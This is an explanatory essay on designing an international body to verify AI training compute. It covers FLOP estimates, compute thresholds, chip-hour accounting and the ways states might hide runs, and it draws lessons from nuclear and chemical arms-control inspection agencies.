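# How to design a body that verifies AI training compute

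## What would the body have to verify?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train one AI model. Verifying it means checking whether states and companies follow agreed rules about it. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would require developers to declare very large training runs, or would ban such runs. A party that secretly broke the rule could gain an advantage over those that followed it, so the proposals assume that somebody can check compliance. As of December 2026, no international body verifies training compute.

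The nearest diplomatic steps stop well short of it. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and for a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The same week, Washington and Beijing agreed to open a dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The understanding that followed in November was about human involvement in military decisions, according to the US Treasury Secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this understanding.

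### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A frontier model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run sets these weights. Computers pass text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this until the developer ends the run. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point format, the usual way of storing numbers with a fractional part. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measure the amount of work done, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

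Training compute can be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For the usual language model design, researchers estimate six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Training a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens of text takes roughly 10^26 FLOP.

No single chip can do that in useful time. Take one with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about what Nvidia's H200 reaches in 16-bit arithmetic. (In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, the Treasury Secretary said in the report by The Straits Times.) Chips fall short of their peak in practice, because data arrive late from memory and from other chips. Assume 40% utilisation, meaning that the chip achieves 40% of its peak on average. Alone it would need some 7,900 years. For a group of chips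 the sum is:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

With 100,000 chips this gives 10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4), or 2.5 million seconds, which is about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it gives about 290 days. Both figures assume identical chips that work on one run without a break. With 100,000 chips, the run would take 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%, so an inspector who knows only the number of chips can estimate its length only within a wide range. The length of a run also affects how often inspectors would need to visit. Monthly visits could miss the 29-day run entirely, but nine in a row would fall within the 290-day run.

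The chips in a run have to combine their results after each small step, which takes very fast links, so developers usually put them together in large data centres. This is not necessary, according to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) In the full report behind that summary, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that a state that wanted to cheat would do so covertly, for instance by spreading a run over many sites. They give 5,000 chips as the sort of site size that could matter. Twenty such sites would hold the 100,000 chips of the example. The run would take longer than 29 days because data move more slowly between cities than within one hall, but how much longer depends on techniques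 that are still improving.

### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an agreed quantity of training compute above which a run must be declared, monitored or forbidden. For example, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can calculate a run's compute before it begins, from the planned model and data, but nobody can yet calculate how dangerous the model will be.

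Training compute is therefore only a stand-in for risk, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. They chose it partly because the field does not understand AI safety well enough to write the rule they would prefer, which would require developers to first get approval for a case that their system is safe. They focus on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data, but accept that a future agreement may also have to cover later training and running finished models. The rule also needs to add up the compute used on the same model across separate runs. Otherwise, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, pause, and use another 3 × 10^25 on the same weights without either run crossing 10^26.

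A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Training compute for frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, or grown 16-fold every two years, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Better algorithms also get more capability out of each operation, so a run just under the threshold becomes more worrying every year. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier while others prepare defences. They define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months, rather than as a fixed count of FLOP. On the assumptions of the worked example, 5,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so their definition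 includes runs well below a 10^26 threshold.

### The claims to check

A verification body would start from declarations, the reports that states and companies make about their chips, sites and training runs. "They kept the rule" is too broad a statement for any inspector to test. It breaks down into four narrower ones:

1. The declared chips are where the declaration puts them.
2. The declared chips did the declared work and no other large job.
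3. There is no large stock of chips outside the declaration.
4. The reported evaluation results are authentic.

The list combines two schemes. Baker and colleagues aim to verify that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. A declared use can fail because the declaration is false or because it accurately describes something the rules forbid. An undeclared use can take place on declared chips during hours missing from the records, or on chips that nobody declared. Verifying all of these parts is meant to rule out any large-scale breach. Scher and Thiergart instead use three policy goals: to locate AI compute, to verify that known compute is not running a large training job, and to verify that model evaluations are authentic. They chose these goals as illustrations and do not claim that the three together would be enough.

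The treaty determines how many of the four a body needs. For example, the body needs evaluation results if the treaty allows runs above 10^26 FLOP once the model has passed safety tests, but not if it simply bans those runs.

Locating declared chips is the most familiar task. Inspectors count them, then install cameras to show that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if states granted physical access.

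Establishing what the chips did is much harder. One approach is compute accounting, which reconciles the chip-hours a site could have supplied with the uses declared for them. In the worked example, a 10^26 run consumes about 69 million chip-hours, and 100,000 chips supply 876 million in a year. If 8% of the year's chip-hours are unexplained, an entire forbidden run could be hidden among them. It isn't clear that anyone could account for chip-hours more precisely than that today against a state determined to cheat. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research, though they add that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still found the technical tools unready. The post sensibly concludes that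 a treaty signed now to pause training would probably mean switching data centres off, since inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off more easily than they can confirm what a running one is computing.

Undeclared chips pose a different problem, because the body wouldn't know where to inspect them. Scher and Thiergart, like MIRI, would mainly track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on spotting secret buildings.

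An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice build a weapon. A state could test a weaker model than the one it deploys and report the harmless score. Proving that a result is authentic means linking the tested model to the one trained or deployed, without letting either side steal the other's secrets. MIRI observes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, so a body could certify an authentic result that is a poor measure of the danger.

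Success on one claim does not make up for failure on another, because a cheat will pick the easiest route. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a whole regime at roughly the detection probability of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a false training record nine times in ten but a hidden site only three times in ten, the figure to plan with is three in ten. This rule does not cover a state that splits its compute between routes. Such a state might put 6 × 10^25 FLOP through unrecorded hours at a declared site and the same again through a hidden one, and so exceed 10^26 in total without crossing it in either place. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin, such as setting the trigger for each check at half the overall threshold.

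### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is incorrect if something in it is untrue, and incomplete if it leaves something out. For example, a state might accurately declare two sites with 100,000 chips and one training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but omit 50,000 chips at a third site. Inspectors could spend years at the two declared sites and find every entry correct without discovering the third.

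This difference has mattered in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, at first concentrated on declared facilities. That system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Governments then strengthened the rules. Baker found no known major failures under the stronger rules, but there were at most a few known attempts at serious cheating.

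The IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" about a country, which covers whether it has diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or kept anything undeclared. It had done so for 74 countries at the end of 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). A body verifying AI compute has to check for gaps in the records of declared sites as well as for undeclared sites, because a known cluster's log could omit three weeks of work.

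### Verification and its neighbours

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines it more loosely, as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. The handbook's older definition is more useful for designing an institution, because it includes a judgement that somebody has to make and answer for.

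For a declared data centre subject to a 10^26 limit on training compute, setting the limit is regulation. Metering the building's power use is monitoring, which UNIDIR treats as the means of getting information for verification. An audit can supply more of that information by examining an organisation's records and practices against a stated standard, usually with the organisation's cooperation. In verification, officials compare the meter readings, the audit and the chip count with the declaration and decide whether it is true. Enforcement is what governments do about a breach, such as imposing sanctions or cutting off chip exports.

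Baker and colleagues leave enforcement out of their scheme and note that nuclear practice also separates it from verification. The IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Hardware could make the two functions harder to separate. A chip that cannot run unapproved work verifies a rule by making a breach impossible, which also gives whoever controls the approvals a means of enforcement.

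Verification can deter violations even if it is imperfect. UNIDIR points out that a violator can never be sure of escaping detection, but that the threat of discovery does little to deter a state willing to accept the consequences.

### Four inspection bodies

Most practical experience with verification comes from arms control. The IAEA, founded in 1957, runs safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept them (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). They covered 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

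The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors have watched states destroy declared stockpiles. They also visit commercial chemical plants, so their experience is relevant to privately owned data centres. In the foreword to a United Nations report, the Secretary-General called the convention's verification arrangements the most far-reaching of any disarmament agreement.

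The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) exists only as a preparatory commission because its 1996 treaty has not entered into force. It still has a working network of about 300 stations that, as Baker describes, detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests. On-site inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force.

The US On-Site Inspection Agency belonged to a single government. The Department of Defense set it up in 1988 to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors at American ones under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of nuclear weapons. Inspection rights under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001, according to *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015). By then the agency had merged into a larger Pentagon body, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

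## How do software and data differ from weapons as things to verify?

The four bodies just described deal with physical things: nuclear material, chemicals, explosions and missiles. A training run uses chips and a dataset to produce a file of weights. Arms inspectors know how to count and guard objects like the chips, but their methods don't work for the dataset or the weights.

### Six objects compared

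The table compares three objects from arms control with three from AI. The missile is a long-range missile in a fixed silo. For files, counting means finding out how many copies exist.

| Object | Can inspectors count it? | Can the owner copy it? | Can it move unseen? | Can inspectors tell it from permitted items? | Can others confirm its destruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Yes | Only by building another | Hardly | Yes, since about 1970 | Yes, by watching |
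| Plutonium | Yes, with some measurement error | No; more of it takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant | In small amounts, though it gives off radiation | Often not; peaceful plants can produce it too | Not easily; owners can only make it harder to use |
| Toxic chemical | Yes, by weight or volume | Only by making more | In small amounts | Sarin, yes; many industrial ingredients, no | Yes, by watching |
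| AI chip | Yes, one by one | Only in an advanced chip factory | A few at a time, yes; a running cluster, hardly | The chip, yes; its use, no | Yes, by watching |
| Model weights | No | Yes, perfectly | Yes, over a network or on a drive | Only by testing the model | One copy, yes; all copies, no |
| Training dataset | No | Yes, perfectly | Yes, over a network or on drives | Rarely; much of it is ordinary text | One copy, yes; all copies, no |

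Weights are easy to move because they take up little space. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes, which fits on a drive that Baker and colleagues price at $90. The 17 trillion tokens of training text for such a model, at four bytes per token, would fill about 35 of these drives. Published weights also spread fast, and a later treaty could not recall the copies. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. Within weeks Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Tencent and Huawei were offering it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026).

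Inspectors can at least identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file and that changes if anyone alters it. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed hashes as a lasting record of software that inspectors had approved in systems such as military drones. The same technique could show that the weights running today are the ones evaluators tested last month, but not how many other copies exist. Someone also has to run the model and test it to learn what it can do, because machine learning produces software that, as Mittelsteadt notes, even talented engineers cannot decipher.

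Chips are much more like missiles than software and data are, although they can still be diverted. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. People can also use chips without possessing them. Dodge and Hochberg, who recount the Singapore case, cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. An inspector who has counted every chip in a building therefore still has to find out who used them and for what.

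In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari list dual use among three ways in which the comparison with arms control falls short. They write that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. This slightly overstates the difference, because a cluster is more like a chemical plant than a nerve agent. Chemical plants make many legitimate products, and inspectors have worked in them since the 1990s.

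### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* uses two variables to explain why states manage to control some technologies with civilian uses but not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how its makers develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert it from one use to the other. If distinguishability is low, inspectors need closer access to detect a breach.

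Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If integration is high, the same access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

Treaties have the best prospects when a technology has few uses and its military and civilian versions look different, as with long-range missiles since 1970. They have the worst prospects when the two versions look the same and the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and place drones and cyber weapons in it. Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states have accepted intrusive inspections of it. Warships are easy to tell apart from civilian ships, but the underlying technology has many uses. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, and each side relied on its own intelligence.

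Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. None of the five cases in the dead zone produced an agreement with verification. The one treaty among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system. But five cases are few, and for one of them, motor vehicles, they record no attempt to negotiate limits. They also scored each technology only as high or low on each variable, by their own criteria. The pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show that agreement on a dead-zone technology is impossible.

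Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. An AI treaty might deliberately create a similar separation. Baker and colleagues mention locking some chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training, which would let inspectors concentrate on the rest.

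Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because any sign of its purpose would lie deep in the software and AI is set to spread through both armies and industry. Their cases leave out components such as microprocessors, so they do not show where large-scale compute belongs. But Vaynman and Volpe expected most of the technologies they left out to score low on distinguishability and high on integration.

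*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is more hopeful, placing frontier computing "uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a large training cluster is a fixed installation that is hard to hide. It uses a lot of power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But its uses are more like those of biotechnology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and a cluster can serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the two variables to general-purpose models and similarly finds compute the most promising input for telling uses apart. But Hickey notes that machines allocated to climate modelling could also run simulations for military planning.

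A compute threshold avoids part of this problem because it applies to civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. They still have to distinguish one very large training run from many smaller jobs, which is a difficult but much narrower task. States made a comparable choice in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans weapons but allows states to produce enriched uranium and plutonium under inspection. The threshold doesn't solve the problem of integration, though, because inspectors would still have to enter buildings where companies, and perhaps armed forces, do unrelated work.

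### From plutonium accounts to chip-hours

Nuclear inspectors don't try to count bomb designs. They follow uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both materials are also fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. The bookkeeping, known as nuclear material accountancy, rests on one sum:

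material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and measures 512 kg at the end. It should have 520 kg, so 8 kg is unaccounted for, which is roughly the amount the IAEA uses as its benchmark for one bomb. Inspectors have to find out whether the gap is a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a diversion.

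The sum works for plutonium because removing some leaves less behind. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the sum can miss a theft. Suppose a laboratory holds one copy of a model's weights on 1 January, records no transfers, and holds one copy on 31 December. The sum gives zero, even if an employee copied the file onto a drive in June and took it home.

Something else has to go into the accounts. Baker and colleagues compare the inputs to AI by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. Datasets and algorithms take up very little. Electricity needs large installations but has countless other uses. High-end chips do fairly well on both counts, and their work comes in a measurable unit, the FLOP, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes. For a site with a known number of chips, the equivalent sum is:

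unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours in the period) − idle chip-hours − chip-hours of verified work

Chip-hours cannot be stored, so an account of them has no opening or closing stock and is harder to recheck than an account of nuclear material. Inspectors who doubt last year's plutonium figure can measure the material again, but for chip-hours they have only meter readings, logs and whatever portions of the work the operator can rerun.

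The size of the error determines how quickly a forbidden run could be hidden within it. In the worked example, a site with 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours a year, and a 10^26 run needs about 69 million. If inspectors cannot explain 5% of the site's chip-hours, the gap is about 44 million a year, equivalent to 5,000 chips running continuously. A forbidden run could fit into that gap in about 19 months.

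A margin of error that looks harmless at one data centre can be far too large for a country with many. If the state had twenty 100,000-chip sites, each with the same 5% gap, the gaps would add up to one whole site. If the state could pool them, the run would take about 29 days, though the slower links between sites would lengthen this. With a 1% gap, the run would take about eight years at one site and about 145 days across all twenty.

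Adding up the accounts from all the sites would make a consistent shortfall easier to detect. If honest errors are random, typically about 5% per site and equally likely to be too high or too low, they would largely cancel across twenty sites, leaving an error of about 1% in the total. A 5% shortfall at every site would then stand out. The errors would not cancel if the inspectors made the same mistaken assumption at every site.

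### Where the error comes from

Counting chip-hours is easier than establishing how much arithmetic the chips did in those hours, which requires estimating utilisation. To count chip-hours, Baker and colleagues suggest an electricity meter on each server's power supply, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

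If inspectors assume 40% utilisation and the operator has quietly reached 50%, the declared work takes only four-fifths of the hours that the inspectors credit to it. At a 100,000-chip site running all year, the remaining fifth would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in just under four months. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to assume a utilisation close to the best achievable. But if inspectors assume 50%, an honest operator that manages only 40% will seem to have a fifth of its hours unexplained. Baker and colleagues propose helping such operators become more efficient, possibly for payment, and admit that this would be a form of technology transfer.

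Redundant work adds another gap. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, which is called recomputation. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run as 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP may be real recomputation, but it could also be another job that the operator passes off as recomputation.

Inspectors could instead estimate operations from electricity, by multiplying the energy a chip uses by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. But that ratio varies with the number format, the traffic to and from memory, and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Several different jobs may also produce the same power reading.

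Baker and colleagues show how an operator could exploit this with two servers. On a given amount of power, the first can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while the second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator reports running A on the first server and B on the second, for a total of 200 operations. It actually runs B on the first and A on the second, which gives 400 operations, half of them hidden. They propose rejecting accounts that assign jobs to machines this inefficiently.

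None of this is ready to support a treaty. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Software that classifies jobs from signals such as power and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, measured by number of jobs rather than chip-hours, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Counters built into the chips could replace much of the estimation. Ansari reports an estimate that hardware controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips. Meanwhile, the EU's rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, as did the revoked American order.

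### How well compute stands in for capability

Even a perfect account of training compute would measure only how much arithmetic went into a model. Governments care about what the model can do, and the relation between arithmetic and capability keeps changing.

One change is that leading models use more and more training compute. Hickey cites a doubling time of about ten months between 2015 and 2022, slower than the UN board's figure of six months. In a year, the largest runs would grow from 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at the slower rate and to 4 × 10^26 at the faster one. A fixed threshold would soon cover models well behind the leaders as well as the leaders.

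Better algorithms are more troublesome, because they let a developer reach the same capability with a smaller run. There is no agreed rate for this, which Hickey attributes to the lack of any single measure of performance. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, after three years a developer could do with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP what once took 10^26. If it halved every eight months, the same would be true after two years. In either case, the 5% gap at a single site would supply enough compute in about ten weeks instead of 19 months. An accounting error that inspectors could accept when the treaty began would therefore become dangerous even if the meters remained just as accurate.

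Developers can also improve results by spending more compute when they use a model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If it writes 20,000 tokens of these steps before a 500-token answer, it uses roughly 40 times the compute of a model that answers directly, with no change in training compute. Daley cites this as a way to add capabilities without a new training run. A rule that counted only training would not cover this extra compute, although the chip-hours would still appear in a site's accounts.

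Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 for under $6 million, and Dodge and Hochberg think the training almost certainly drew on the outputs of Western models. If so, R1's compute figure leaves out the much larger effort that went into those models.

AI is harder to verify than chemical weapons because it changes faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons procedures from 1997 still largely hold because the weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months. A compute threshold is therefore best seen as a workable warning sign for the near term, which is Daley's view.

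### Is counting compute a category error?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject this whole line of thinking. They consider it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. In their view AI is a general-purpose capability, and the real contest is over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, and that they edited it.)

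This is right about models but much less persuasive about compute thresholds, because inspectors would count chips. A threshold limits how much arithmetic goes into training and does not cover what people later do with the result. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls on chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, which governments cannot enforce without keeping track of chips. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar, counting scarce material because anyone can copy a bomb design.

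This reply is weaker against the second part of their objection. They list GPU-hours (chip-hours, in the terms used here), model weights, engineering talent and electricity, and claim that "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." That is too strong for chip-hours, which meters can record. But an export official mainly needs to know who gets a chip, while a treaty inspector also needs to know what it was then used for inside a rival's building. Nobody has yet shown that compute accounting can establish this against a determined state. The objection also applies fully to rules about how people use a model, and it counts against any attempt to verify evaluation results, which concern models rather than chips.

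Models are also easier to copy than bombs, which affects how quickly the accounts have to work. Each additional bomb needs its own plutonium, whereas an additional copy of a model needs only enough chips to run it, not a second training run. Daley points out that inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the state has trained and copied the model have provided information but no warning. Nuclear-style accounts that close once a year would therefore be too slow. In the worked example, the inspectors would have to notice the missing chip-hours in less than 29 days.

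## Which functions should one body combine?

Speed is a strong argument for a single body. If inspectors in one organisation notice missing chip-hours, analysts in another interpret them and a committee in a third rules on them, a 29-day training run may be over before anyone acts. But some of the functions interfere with each other, and a state that distrusts one part of the body may refuse to open its data centres to any of it.

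### Nine functions and what each needs

Between them, arms control agreements and AI proposals give nine functions to somebody:

- Inspection means visiting sites and examining chips, meters and records to test a declaration. Inspectors need a list of sites, instruments they can trust and some idea of how a cheat would proceed.
- Technology security means keeping sensitive technology from those not entitled to it, both in trade and during inspections. Officials who license chip exports need inspectors to tell them whether earlier shipments are still where the buyer promised to keep them.
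- Threat analysis means judging who could break the rules, by what route, and what a breach would make possible. Analysts need inspection results, trade records and current knowledge of how developers train models.
- Standard-setting covers thresholds, such as 10^26 FLOP, and technical rules, such as where an operator must fit a power meter. Those who set standards need analysts to tell them which limits matter and inspectors to tell them which limits they can check.
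- Research on verification tools produces the meters, cameras and software that inspectors use. Engineers need to try their tools in working data centres and hear what went wrong.
- Hosting and escorting means receiving foreign inspectors, taking them to the site and making sure that they see what the agreement allows and no more. Escorts need to know the inspectors' rights as well as the host's secrets.
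- Judging compliance means deciding whether the evidence amounts to a breach. The judges need the inspectors' evidence and the accused state's explanation.
- Enforcement, for instance through sanctions, needs a finding that other governments will believe.
- Sharing benefits means giving members chips, models or expertise in return for accepting the rules. The givers need assurance that the recipients comply.

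Nearly all of these needs are for information, which two organisations can exchange without merging. So one function's dependence on another isn't enough reason to combine them. It matters more whether separate organisations would share the information too slowly or withhold too much of it, and whether doing both jobs would give staff a reason to do one of them badly.

### The On-Site Inspection Agency

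The US On-Site Inspection Agency is the main precedent for combining functions. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, the United States had no organisation that could carry out the inspections (Willford 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*). Reagan ordered the Department of Defense to create one on 15 January 1988, and the agency formally existed eleven days later. Its first director started on 1 February, its first 40 staff arrived a week later, and inspections began on 1 July.

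The agency's first charter gave it two main responsibilities, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. It was to manage American inspections in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and all American activity connected with Soviet inspections of American missile sites.

Under the treaty, each side could inspect the other's sites and had to provide an escort team for the whole of every visit to its own. American inspectors could visit 130 Soviet sites, and Soviet inspectors could visit 31 American ones, most of them in countries the United States had to coordinate with. The agency put inspection and escort in two divisions of the same operations directorate. Its Frankfurt office met Soviet inspectors on their way to missile sites in West Germany and gave American teams their equipment and final instructions before they flew to Moscow.

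The same kind of person could work on inspections abroad or escort duty at home. Some of the first officers had served in units that operated the missiles, some had been military attachés in the Soviet Union, and a few had helped with the final negotiations in Geneva. Many of the enlisted staff were Russian linguists, who interpreted for American inspectors abroad and escorted Soviet inspectors at home. Before the treaty took effect, the agency held mock inspections in the United States and Europe to work out its procedures.

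Other departments influenced the agency but did not run it. The director reported to the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition. The head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency appointed the principal deputy, the Secretary of State nominated a deputy for international negotiations, and the director of the FBI chose a deputy for counterintelligence. The president set up a process across several departments to give the agency policy guidance. The charter gave the agency two responsibilities, which did not include judging whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. So in 1988 the agency combined two of the nine functions and drew on diplomacy and counterintelligence through a few senior posts.

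The agency grew as its work expanded beyond the INF treaty. Planners had expected the INF mission to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The agency had 241 people at the end of 1990, when it still worked almost entirely on that treaty. But President Bush had told it in May 1990 to prepare for new agreements on long-range missiles, nuclear tests, chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe. Its staff grew to 517 by the end of 1991 and more than 840 by the end of 1996. Willford attributes much of the growth in 1991 to the treaty on conventional forces, which had six official languages and required many inspections. In the treaty's first 120 days, the United States inspected other countries' forces 44 times and received 23 inspections.

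Some of the new work had little to do with treaties. In July 1991 the agency began to supply linguists, weapons experts and surveillance flights to the UN commission that was disarming Iraq. In early 1992 it sent 38 people to distribute over 2,200 tons of food and medicine in the former Soviet Union, because it had Russian speakers who knew the country. An organisation with rare skills attracts tasks that its founders did not plan. An AI body's staff would understand data centres and be just as much in demand, so its founders would do well to write down what it is not allowed to do.

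Both histories are the agency's own publications, which makes them better evidence of what it did than of how well it did it.

### The Defense Threat Reduction Agency

In 1998 the Department of Defense merged the On-Site Inspection Agency with the Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviewed exports of sensitive technology, and the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons. The new Defense Threat Reduction Agency handled inspection, escorting, technology security and much of the threat analysis. The technology-security office later became separate again.

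This sequence shows that a government can house these functions together. It is weak evidence that they work better that way, because departments also merge agencies to save on headquarters costs, and an office can leave for reasons unrelated to its results.

It is also a precedent for a national agency, which limits what an international body can borrow from it. American escorts and inspectors both served the United States, so the agency could hunt for Soviet missiles and guard American secrets without divided loyalties. An international body that escorted its own inspectors would be protecting the host from its own staff. The American model therefore fits the national office that each member state would need to receive inspectors, prepare companies for them and decide what they may not see. Many of the buildings would belong to competing companies, and each would want its secrets kept from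 the others as well as from foreigners, a problem that was less pressing in 1988.

### Two divisions of labour for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a much stricter limit than the 10^26 threshold used so far, and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would hold the political power. The technical body under it would have seven divisions: chip tracking and manufacturing, chip use, research controls, information, technical reviews, administration and finance, and legal and compliance.

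That technical body would track chips from the factory, approve every transfer of them, choose the inspection methods, lead research on better ones, and propose changes to the thresholds. Member states would carry out much of the inspecting with their own people and intelligence services, and the body would only coordinate that work. The Executive Council would decide whether a member had broken the agreement. It could then demand that the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Each member would also need a domestic agency to police the restrictions on AI research.

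Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the work among four institutions. National regulators would assess large training runs and might eventually have to approve them. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards, monitor and inspect, and promote research, access and benefit sharing. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, member states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The United States and its allies would build frontier models together in a fourth institution.

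Both plans put inspection and technical standards in the same organisation and leave punishment to governments. Scher and colleagues also assign technology security to the technical body, while Belfield leaves it to exporting states. Belfield's agency would have what he calls a dual mandate, copied from the IAEA, to spread a technology and to police it. None of the seven divisions in the MIRI draft has the task of spreading the technology, although members would benefit from being allowed to own and use AI chips at all.

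Their aims explain much of this. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at every mental task, possibly for decades, so the body would have few new models to hand out. Belfield wants frontier development to continue under agreed safeguards, and needs something to offer countries that accept inspection but have no frontier industry.

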